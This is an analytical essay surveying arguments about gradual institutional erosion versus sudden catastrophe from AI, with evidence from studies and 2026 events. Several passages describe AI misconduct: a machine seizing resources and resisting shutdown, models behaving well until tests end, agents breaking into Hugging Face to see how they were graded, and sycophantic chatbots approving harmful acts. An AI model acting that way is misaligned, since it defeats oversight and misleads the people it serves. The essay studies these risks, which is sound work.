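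AI also lets institutions make decisions without explaining or debating them. If an insurer's software rejects a medical bill, the patient may learn only that the cost has gone up, not which rule applied or whether it was a good one. The institution then loses the arguments through which people discover that a rule is unjust or out of date. It also loses the employee who might refuse to follow such a rule. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. Hartzog and Silbey doubt that an AI system could show this kind of courage, because it has no job or reputation to risk by defying its superiors.

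Finally, AI isolates people. Someone who asks a chatbot has less need to ask a colleague, and a chatbot that always agrees gives no practice in handling disagreement. Careless use can also make colleagues respect each other less. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey of people who had received "workslop", AI output that creates more work for whoever receives it. After receiving it, 42 per cent saw the sender as less trustworthy and 54 per cent saw the sender as less creative.

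### Law, universities and the press

Hartzog and Silbey's legal example is a hypothetical tax office that tells someone to pay $100,000 in back taxes because an AI system has found the debt. Officials assume the system is accurate and unbiased but cannot say how it reached the figure. Even if the amount is correct, the citizen has no explanation to challenge and cannot tell whether the office would treat a similar person the same way. The rule of law is supposed to prevent this kind of arbitrary power.

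At universities, students who leave the thinking to AI do not learn how to learn. Researchers may shift towards questions that suit computation and neglect those that require interpretation. Students also lose trust when they discover that a professor has used AI to prepare classes. In the long run, the public may see less reason to pay for universities.

The most immediate threat to the press is the flood of inexpensive AI-generated text and video. It competes with reporting for attention, and a falsehood takes far more effort to refute than to produce. Hartzog and Silbey also worry that newsrooms under financial pressure will use AI for work that requires judgement. Good reporters decide which questions to ask and sometimes anger powerful people by asking them.

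In each example, the institution at first keeps running without serving its purpose. The tax office still collects taxes, and the university still awards degrees. But Hartzog and Silbey expect many institutions to eventually stop running altogether, because they think institutions that cannot adapt and have lost public confidence will not survive.

They consider whether better design could prevent this, for example by always keeping a named person accountable and letting staff check the system's work. They doubt that such safeguards would hold up against the pressure to save time and money. Their proposals include outright bans on some practices, such as facial recognition surveillance, along with efforts to reduce inequality and strengthen local government.

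### Objections and replies

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI with. In his abstract, reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he argues that they measure AI against institutions as they ought to work. Actual courts are slow and expensive, and many people cannot afford a lawyer. For them, the alternative to flawed legal advice from a chatbot is often no advice.

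Hartzog and Silbey partly anticipated this. They accept that institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some time, and claim only that adding AI makes them worse, not that removing it would mend them. But they do not answer Perlman's main point. A chatbot that helps a tenant challenge an unlawful eviction may strengthen the rule of law, even if it weakens some lawyers' skills. Finding the overall effect would require measuring both effects, and *How AI Destroys Institutions* relies mainly on theory and individual cases.

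In a review for Jotwell, the law professor Paul Horwitz finds Perlman's question somewhat beside the point. He thinks the article is strong because it treats institutions as social practices as well as producers of verdicts or degrees. A faster court could still be a worse institution if nobody in it had to give reasons. Horwitz's own reservation is that institutions began to decay long before AI, which he compares to an accelerant poured on a burning house. In 2020, staff at the *New York Times* revolted against the editor of its opinion pages and the publisher gave in, which to Horwitz showed that respect for roles and ranks was already weak.

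The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus admires the article but wants its title to specify generative AI. He points out in *How Generative AI is destroying society* that the criticism applies to current approaches, not to every possible kind of AI. If general-purpose chatbots are the problem, a court or newspaper could instead commission tools that show their reasoning and leave decisions to staff. Hartzog and Silbey discussed such specialised tools with the law professor Alan Rozenshtein in *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026). The three also discussed the mismatch between Hartzog and Silbey's sweeping diagnosis and their more modest proposals.

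### Evidence from conversations with Claude

If either argument is right, people will hand over judgements they used to make themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

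They count a person as disempowered to the extent that the person holds false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. Losing a skill is not enough by this standard, because someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go with GPS. Some of the lost expertise that worries Hartzog and Silbey would therefore be harmless to the individual, although losing it might still harm an institution.

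A conversation rarely reveals a person's true values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured *potential* for disempowerment, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. Confirming a user's delusions counts as severe potential to distort beliefs. They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. One version of Claude screened out irrelevant conversations and a stronger version rated the rest. In a test, over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, a fairly loose standard with only four levels.

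| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs of beliefs actually distorted | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs of actions actually distorted | 0.018% | 5,600 |
| User in a severely vulnerable state | 0.3% | 300 |

Severe potential to distort users' beliefs was more common than severe potential to distort their value judgements or actions, but the latter two each still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. The researchers found no clear case in which a value judgement had actually been distorted. Their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following advice seldom return to tell the chatbot.

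The risk was concentrated in conversations about personal matters. It was moderate or severe in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of use. In some conversations, Claude wrote complete romantic messages for the user and said how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users later regretted sending such messages and said things like "it wasn't me".

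These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The study does not show whether that is worse than what happens without AI, since people also get bad advice from friends, horoscopes and internet forums. It also did not follow people from one conversation to the next, as Li and colleagues recommend for slow harms.

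The connection to society-wide disempowerment is also indirect. Someone who lets Claude write a love letter has not lost influence over the government. Sharma and colleagues suggest that work could provide a link. Before AI replaces people outright, teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If those teams produce work that does not reflect their human members' values, the economy and culture could start to drift from those values while people still appear to be in charge.

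Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over that period, especially after May 2025, though the cause is unclear and the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its models to earn such approval could unintentionally make the problem worse.

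## The view that sudden catastrophe is the main danger

Someone can accept that AI weakens institutions and still think that an AI takeover or an engineered pandemic deserves attention first. This view often starts from Toby Ord's picture of "a single decisive event", which Kasirzadeh quotes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Ord contrasts it with events that are bad only in combination.

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, without mentioning speed. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* collects passages in which he allows for slow catastrophes. For climate change, he counts the catastrophe as happening when disaster becomes unavoidable, even if the disaster comes much later. He would also count it as a catastrophe if the world stayed as it is forever when a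 far better one had been possible. A "decisive" moment may therefore be a point of no return that people pass without noticing. The definition leaves open whether sudden routes are the greater danger.

### The takeover argument

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) begins with the power people have gained by planning, learning and working together. Carlsmith thinks that building agents much better at these things is "playing with fire". Some writers compare humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". He notes that chimpanzees are smarter than mice but never ruled them. He also notes that people can shape the AI they build, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

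His main argument consists of six claims about the years up to 2070, each of which assumes the earlier ones:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what power over people would gain them.
2. Companies and governments have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
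3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive enough to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and together they cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe.

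Carlsmith defends the fourth claim by arguing that power helps with almost any goal, so a machine might seek it even though nobody asked it to. In an example credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine whose only task is to prove a mathematical theorem might take over the world's resources to build more computers. It would also have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because then it could not finish the proof. It would not need to hate people or be conscious to do any of this. Philosophers call the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims *instrumental convergence*.

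Developers would presumably test for such behaviour. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as one condition for a takeover that some systems can distinguish training from real use. A system with that ability could behave well until the tests were over.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a much more confident conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow modern AI more than they design it, adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well, without understanding how it works inside. The system may then pursue goals that only resemble the ones its developers wanted. People, for instance, evolved a taste for sweet, energy-rich food, and then invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them. A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would have uses for the materials and energy that people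 need to live. Yudkowsky and Soares also stress that developers can practise only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and that their methods must then work the first time on one strong enough to do so.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the takeover argument needs a strong form of instrumental convergence, which its leading defences do not establish. It is much harder to show that AI systems would actually pursue power, and on a scale that permanently disempowers humanity, than to show that more money or computing power would help with most goals. Most people would find a billion dollars useful, for example, but few would rob a bank to get it.

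This objection is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, who are nearly certain of the outcome, than for Carlsmith, who in 2022 put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at over 10 per cent. His argument also does not require a sudden leap in ability or a single dominant machine. The power-seeking in his fifth claim may add up across many systems and failures, so such a takeover could be fairly gradual.

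### Time to react

Ord argues that existential risks require "foresight rather than trial and error", because they allow no second chances. Nobody can try a second policy after a virus has killed everyone. A slow decline, by contrast, leaves room for trial and error. If a government lets software decide benefit claims and the decisions are bad, claimants can complain, a court can intervene and the next government can try something else.

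But people do not always learn from trial and error, as Ord himself has pointed out. Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) quotes him as saying that trial and error works only while people still feel the sting of the last error, which may mean within a couple of election cycles. He was explaining why countries prepare badly for rare disasters such as COVID-19, but slow harm may never be felt that sharply in the first place. If confidence in the courts fell by one percentage point a year, no single year's drop would be bad enough to decide an election.

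It may also become too late to act long before the harm is complete. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2002 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a very slow catastrophe, the erosion of humanity's potential or core values. Bostrom thought it could still matter for policy because "near-term choices" might make it inevitable.

Time is worth even less if the decline damages people's ability to react. Suppose that a decline becomes irreversible after 40 years, and that a healthy society needs 10 years to notice it, agree on a remedy and carry it out. That society can begin as late as year 30. Now suppose that each year of decline adds six months to the time it needs. It must then begin by year 20, when the remedy would take 20 years and exactly 20 remain. If each year of decline adds a full year, the last chance comes in year 15. (The numbers are invented.)

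Even 15 years is far more warning than a takeover or an engineered virus might give. The warning is useful as long as someone can still measure the decline and persuade others to act. A slow decline could lose this advantage if independent newspapers, honest official statistics and other means of raising the alarm failed first. But countries are unlikely to all lose these at the same time, and people in one country can often see what is going wrong in another.

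### What people can undo

Extinction is permanent, while a ruined court system can be rebuilt. Ord said of extinction in a 2019 talk, "There would be no coming back." If two disasters are equally likely and only one is certain to be permanent, it makes sense to worry more about that one.

Ord's term "existential catastrophe" covers more than extinction, however. In the same talk he described "a world in ruins", where civilisation has collapsed and can never return, and "a world in chains", under a totalitarian regime that lasts indefinitely. In *The Precipice*, he includes worlds where civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form. Gradual disempowerment could lead to a world like that.

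Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also counts outcomes about as bad as extinction as existential catastrophes, but points out that, unlike extinction, they may not be clearly permanent when they happen. If a dictator used AI to take over the world, nobody could be sure at first that the regime would last for ever. One of the definitions Greaves considers therefore depends on how much value people should *expect* to lose.

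Suppose that a permanent world dictatorship would be as bad as extinction, and that a new world dictatorship had a 30 per cent chance of being permanent. Its expected harm would be 30 per cent of the harm of extinction, leaving aside the suffering it caused before it fell. A new dictatorship would have to be a little over three times as likely as extinction to matter as much. The chance of recovery is a reason to give slow harms less weight, but not to ignore them. How much less weight they should get depends on how often societies recover.

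Human extinction is also hard to cause. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people live in many places and circumstances, and that some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Most sudden disasters would therefore leave survivors. If a pandemic suddenly killed half of humanity, the other half could try to rebuild.

The fact that survivors can rebuild but the dead cannot therefore distinguishes extinction from other disasters better than it distinguishes sudden routes from slow ones. It also gives little support to Carlsmith's version of the takeover argument, in which people lose power but do not necessarily die. He needs another reason to think they could never regain it.

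### Damage that resists repair

Carlsmith's reason is that a power-seeking AI would work against the repairs. He contrasts this with a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown, where the damage is "passive". A capable AI system might try to spread and outwit the people containing it, while radioactive contamination, though hard to clean up, does neither.

Engineers usually make technology safer by investigating accidents and fixing the faults that caused them, and they expect the fixes to hold. An intelligent AI system working against them would undermine this process. It might respond to each fix by trying a new approach, and a good safety record might mean that it was waiting for a better opportunity.

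The comparison works well against a slow route of accidents, like the chain of blackouts and failing hospitals in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Almost everyone in such a collapse would want it to end. But some slow harms have defenders, such as dictators who resist removal and companies that lobby against regulation of a harmful product they profit from. Competition can also keep a harm going when nobody wants it.

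Unlike a superintelligence, human defenders are no cleverer than their opponents and depend on other people to carry out their orders (unless AI frees them from that dependence, as Kulveit and colleagues fear). An AI that opposed everyone would still be worse, since no person could hope to inherit its position or bargain for a share. Thorstad raises the question of whether such an AI will exist, so this reason for ranking the slow route lower can be no stronger than the takeover argument.

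### Which comes first

Very capable AI may also arrive before institutions collapse. Carlsmith considered risks up to 2070, but some people in the industry now expect the critical period much sooner. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity". In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the collapse comes in 2040, after years of mounting damage. Most of that damage would not yet have occurred on Coxon's timetable.

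But erosion does not have to be complete to matter. It only has to leave people less able to control AI by the time very capable systems arrive. Sienicki and Sienicki express this relationship as a gap:

*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

Here *C*<sub>AI</sub> is the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences, and *C*<sub>control</sub> is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and stop these systems. *G* is the difference between the two at time *t*. Neither quantity has agreed units, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a widening gap does not by itself mean that control is inadequate.

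A made-up example shows how partial erosion of institutions could still matter. If AI capability starts at 20 and rises by 10 a year, while control starts at 60 and rises by 5, capability overtakes control after eight years. If weaker institutions mean that control rises by only 2 a year, capability overtakes it after five, even though no institution has collapsed and control still improves every year.

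Capable AI could also speed up gradual disempowerment, which depends on AI that can replace people at most kinds of work. A breakthrough that made a takeover possible might therefore make disempowerment possible too. Even if the first very capable systems did not seize power, they would still affect jobs, politics and culture. Expecting such systems soon is a good reason to work on takeover first, but a weaker reason to think takeover is the greater danger overall.

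### Institutions as a defence against sudden danger

People who give priority to sudden catastrophe can still value institutions, because institutions may stop it. Ord opens his book with a case from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962 an American warship dropped depth charges as warning shots to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, had lost radio contact, thought that war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The rules required the consent of the political officer, who gave it. On the other three submarines in the group, the agreement of those two officers would have been enough. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard B-59, so his consent was needed too. He refused and persuaded the captain to surface.

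Ord attributes the escape to luck, since Arkhipov could have been on another submarine. The escape also depended on a rule that gave him a veto and a captain who still obeyed it. To rely less on luck, a society would need more such rules and people prepared to use them.

Ord (2022), in *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?*, sets out what that would involve on a world scale. Humanity has to put out the fires already burning, such as the threat of nuclear war, but it also needs the equivalent of fire brigades and fire-safety codes to keep the risk low for good. He thinks that an international institution for this purpose would need four things:

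- the foresight to spot dangers early, with the help of expert forecasters;
- "extremely high trust" from the public and from elites in many countries;
- a strong ability to coordinate governments, because the burdens of avoiding a risk fall unevenly on them;
- support that lasts for generations, as support for some national constitutions has.

Ord was writing about existential risks in general, but his list is a clear statement of why someone worried about sudden catastrophe should care about trust and cooperation. He suggests the international panel of climate scientists as a partial model, because it tries to establish the state of scientific agreement openly and with input from every country. *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, which reprints much of the essay, objects that political elites cannot supply such trust because it has to grow upwards from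 local communities.

On the slow route, AI is supposed to erode trust and coordination, among other things. If Ord is right that humanity needs them to prevent sudden catastrophes, then the slow route is a risk factor for the sudden ones, and nobody can rank the two as if they were independent. Kasirzadeh similarly points out that countries built up their nuclear arsenals gradually, and that each addition slightly raised the risk of a war that could begin within minutes.

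Researchers have often treated AI ethics and existential risk as separate subjects. Kasirzadeh cites a 2023 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that his concerns "are different" from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. He did not regard hers as "existentially serious". Some of them may not be, since a harm can be unjust without weakening a society's ability to stop a pandemic or a dangerous AI system.

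Someone who ranks sudden routes first could argue that only a few institutions need protecting. AI laboratory inspectors and disease monitors might do their jobs well even while universities and newspapers decline. But inspectors need courts to enforce their orders, and they often need a whistleblower or a reporter to tell them where to look. Disease monitors can detect an outbreak in days and still fail to contain it if the public does not believe them.

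## The view that societies notice and adapt

On the slow route, people would have years to notice the damage and fight it. Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the best-known slow scenarios leave out most of that fight. His critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, appeared in August 2026 and focuses on two of them, Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" and the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. He credits both with taking the economy, politics and culture seriously, but doubts that events would unfold as either describes.

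One complaint, from Jedlička, is that in both scenarios each harm makes the next one worse and nothing counteracts this. In terms of the toy model of damage and repair, the scenarios leave out any repair that increases with the damage.

Jedlička blames *technological determinism*, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. (A weaker version allows society some influence but still treats technology as the stronger force.) Kulveit and colleagues, for example, write of "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives". Jedlička prefers a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

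Both scenarios also treat society as a set of connected systems. That approach can trace how a shock travels from banks to hospitals, but it explains little about who would resist and who would side with the AI companies, so people appear mostly as onlookers. In earlier upheavals, people actively resisted. The English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s.

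This criticism is slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh draws her path as a zigzag because societies partly recover along the way, and Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, although they expect automated police and armies to defeat it. The Luddites are also a weak example, since their direct impact was short-lived, as Jedlička concedes. But he is right that both papers describe the harms in far more detail than the resistance, so readers cannot judge how much resistance would change the outcome.

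### How people change the course of a technology

Jedlička fills the gap with mechanisms from sociology, economics and psychology. Some would hold AI's harms back and others would entrench them.

To adapt, a society first has to interpret what is happening, and people respond to what they believe, whether or not they are right. Customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, the political effect of layoffs depends on whether the public blames AI, even if the real cause was bad management.

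Leaders' beliefs about AI can also be self-fulfilling. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that AI should be called "super intelligence" and that whoever wins it wins. A government that believes this has a reason to race, which gives its rivals a reason to race too.

Beliefs have larger effects once people organise around them. Karl Marx predicted a conflict between workers and capitalists, and political movements then used his theory to help bring it about. Resistance to AI is still small, but Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023, and other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data. Jedlička points out that the people now losing work to technology are often highly skilled, which may make them better organisers than earlier displaced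 workers. He also expects people to mobilise against this resistance. Those whose jobs and businesses depend on AI could become "AI-loyalists" and fight to keep it spreading.

Early choices can be hard to undo, which economists call *lock-in*. Britain settled a long dispute over the width of railway tracks by law in 1846. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped the same width displace more than 20 others. Decisions about what text to train a model on, what rules to give it and whether to let anyone download it could have similarly lasting effects on later models. Lock-in preserves bad arrangements as readily as good ones, so it offers no general protection.

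Differences between countries may offer more protection. The European Union's tradition of workers' rights and social security could soften the effects of job losses, while the Chinese Communist Party can restrict both AI companies and public debate about them. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". But a party's firm control over AI would not give its citizens any influence, and Kulveit and colleagues would add that rivalry pushes all governments towards the same choices.

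The remaining mechanisms start in the home. Jedlička cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues (2026) in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak but offered warmth and touch. When separated from their mothers, the children turned to the robots for comfort. People who grow up attached to AI may later defend it. *Reactance*, the urge to regain a freedom that seems threatened, has the opposite effect. A teenager whose AI tutor monitors them all day may come to hate it. There is no conclusive evidence yet on whether AI replaces human relationships in the long run, so it is unclear which response would be more common.

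### A rupture caused by expectation

Jedlička does not expect adaptation to be smooth, or even peaceful. Writers on AI use *technological singularity* for a hypothetical point at which AI improves so fast that it transforms the world. Jedlička coins *social singularity* for a rupture in society that people cause because they expect a technological singularity. The reaction has to be strong enough to redirect the development of AI, so ordinary protests or delays in regulation would not count.

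Such a rupture could come first and prevent the technological one, which would make the prediction self-defeating. It could also fail to stop the technology from arriving.

The timing would be very hard to predict, partly because people have different thresholds for joining a revolt. Jedlička cites a 1978 paper by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will join a riot once enough others have. One person needs nobody else, another needs one rioter to be there already, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the next follows, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the person who needs one other rioter is replaced by somebody who needs two, the first person riots alone. An opinion poll would show hardly any difference between the two crowds. A quiet public may therefore be much closer to revolt than it looks, or much further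 away.

A failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently, and a successful one might turn against AI companies and researchers. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias and points out that societies have escaped many technological traps so far, but none involved machines more intelligent than people. He concedes that events might follow the slow scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

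His critique therefore widens the range of possible futures without showing that the bad ones are unlikely. He gives no probabilities and, as he acknowledges, does not specify when one mechanism would outweigh another. A violent enough rupture could even be the triggering event in Kasirzadeh's account of collapse.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more confident. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They see AI as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and they expect its transformative effects to take decades.

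They expect this delay because a technology has to pass through four stages, each with its own speed limit:

1. *Invention*: researchers develop a method, such as the large language model behind a chatbot.
2. *Innovation*: companies turn the method into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code.
3. *Early adoption*: individuals start to use the products and learn what they are good for.
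4. *Adaptation*: organisations, professions and laws change to make full use of them.

Faster progress at the first stage does little to speed up the last. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. They also report that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, nearly a year after the first ones came out, and that use rose dramatically only when OpenAI's GPT-5 began to switch to them automatically.

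Slow adaptation protects people only from harms that require institutions to change first. A ministry must reorganise before an AI system can run it, but a lonely person can start confiding in a chatbot immediately. The remedy for harms of the second kind may have to come from courts, schools and regulators, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe reform of "sclerotic institutions" as slow and uncertain. On their own account, some social harms could therefore spread well before anyone corrects them.

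They accept that such harms are hard to foresee. The guide notes that delusions linked to chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened. This is their main reason for making resilience the aim of policy, by which they mean that governments should prepare to absorb and repair damage instead of trying to prevent every harm. The original essay recommended resilience for catastrophic risks, and the guide extends it to "more diffuse" ones.

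The recommendation is sensible, but resilience depends on trusted agencies, honest information and people who cooperate in a crisis. The recommendation assumes these will last, which proponents of the slow route dispute. If AI weakens them, repairing damage as it appears will work less and less well.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the essay from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes six of its claims, starting with the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. It also argues that restricting what AI systems can do (*control*) is not enough without giving them the right goals (*alignment*).

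### What Narayanan and Kapoor have revised

The events of 2026 put the essay under strain. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) were taking a cybersecurity test. They got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, admit three mistakes:

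- They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. The guide had placed the risks at the point "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed".
- They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.
- They had underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

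Kapoor and Narayanan also now call AI control an unsolved problem that needs research, better tools and changes in how companies work. A year earlier they had written that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They remain "cautiously optimistic", though, and still think that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

One of their predictions has held only narrowly. The guide forecast that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at predicting geopolitical events. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The gap was about 20 points in spring 2025.

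Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents support another part of their view, the "continuity hypothesis". People discovered the agents' misbehaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. The public reacted fiercely, and society still had time to act on the warning.

That is good evidence about break-ins, which have a victim and leave records on a computer. A gradual loss of trust has no victim and leaves no such records. Li and colleagues' reasons why slow harms escape notice apply fully to it, so a prompt reaction to break-ins is little evidence that societies would react promptly to a loss of trust.

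### How people and governments reacted in 2026

Voters were willing to act. On 3 November, Americans voted on 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centres in nearly every case, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

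The opponents' reasons were mostly utility bills, water use and air pollution. These are legitimate concerns, but they have little to do with honesty, trust or the state of the courts. Some may also be exaggerated. *Andy Masley on Why Data Centers Aren't the Real AI Problem* (Mounk, 2026) argues that fears about water are overblown, but treats the electricity's effect on the climate as a real problem. Fewer data centres could slow AI down and give institutions more time, whatever voters intended. But a company that one town turns away can build in another, and a shortage of computers would not make existing chatbots less sycophantic.

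The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, quickly opened an investigation in the summer and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It didn't have to wait for Congress because it already had the power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists the commission's investigation among several inquiries into the Hugging Face incident, along with those of a Senate subcommittee and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida.

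They worry that talk of "rogue" agents directs investigators' attention to the model's behaviour and away from the managers who decided how to test it, which could give the company a defence. Singh (2026) similarly argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that outside evaluators may find a failure, but somebody also has to determine what the company must do about it. A subpoena only gathers information, but it will count as correction if companies change what they do.

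The European Union introduced one AI rule quickly and postponed others. An amendment to its AI Act that took effect on 27 July banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of people. The ban began to apply about four months later, on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). High-risk systems include AI that helps decide who gets a job, a university place or a welfare benefit, and AI that assists judges.

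A delay can produce better rules if regulators use the time well. Still, the EU acted fastest on a harm with obvious victims and an obvious culprit, and postponed the duties that most directly affect institutions. Australia's Robodebt scheme showed how much damage an automated system can do in institutions.

Attention may also fade before the postponed rules apply. Sinha observes that alarm about AI safety has taken over public debate about once a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments. The alarm in September followed the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

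### Late, captured or aimed at the wrong target

Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. wrote before Jedlička, but their arguments suggest a reply. They can accept that societies push back and still doubt that the pushback will be timely, independent and well aimed.

The events of 2026 give them some support on aim, since voters and officials went after data centres, break-ins and fake nudes, all of which are easy to see. Independence is harder to judge. Singh reports that OpenAI has backed a provision in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, that would make independent verification mandatory. Singh also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. This could mean that public pressure is working, or that the companies are helping to design the checks on themselves, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect of an industry with growing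 wealth and influence. A good test of independence would be whether an evaluator can stop a company from releasing a model.

Their best argument is that the resistance Jedlička expects could be strongest now, while the harm is small, and weakest when people need it most. Strikes and revolts work because employers and rulers need people, and gradual disempowerment would remove that need. The Hollywood writers had bargaining power in 2023 because studios could not make new shows for long without them. If AI could write the scripts, a strike would cost a studio little.

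Jedlička could answer that people are already organising while they still have this power. They are, which makes a scenario without opposition hard to believe. But they would have to use some of that power to keep it, for example by insisting on human judges, officials and soldiers. The data centre votes, the Federal Trade Commission's investigation and the nudification ban all have other purposes.

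## Does AI make people less honest and less cooperative?

The four views differ mainly about what happens after people become less cooperative. Since 2025, several groups have tested the earlier step, whether AI makes people less cooperative. Most of their experiments lasted minutes, and some measured only what people said they would do.

### Flattery and apologies

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, appeared in its final form in *Science* in March 2026. The researchers first measured how often 11 AI models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, approved of what users had done or planned to do.

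| What the user wrote | Number of queries | How often the models approved |
|---|---|---|
| A request for personal advice | 3,027 | 48% more than people, who approved in 39% of cases |
| A post about a quarrel in which Reddit readers had blamed the writer | 2,000 | 51%, against 0% for the readers |
| A statement about a potentially harmful act, such as lying or forging a signature | 6,560 | 47% |

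Overall, the models approved 49 per cent more often than people did. This is probably a difference in percentage points, because the Reddit readers approved of none of the posts and no number is 49 per cent more than zero. (The zero reflects how Cheng and colleagues chose the posts. They took only those whose writers the forum had condemned.)

The models rarely said outright that users were right. In one example (Stanford University, 2026), a user had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. A model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

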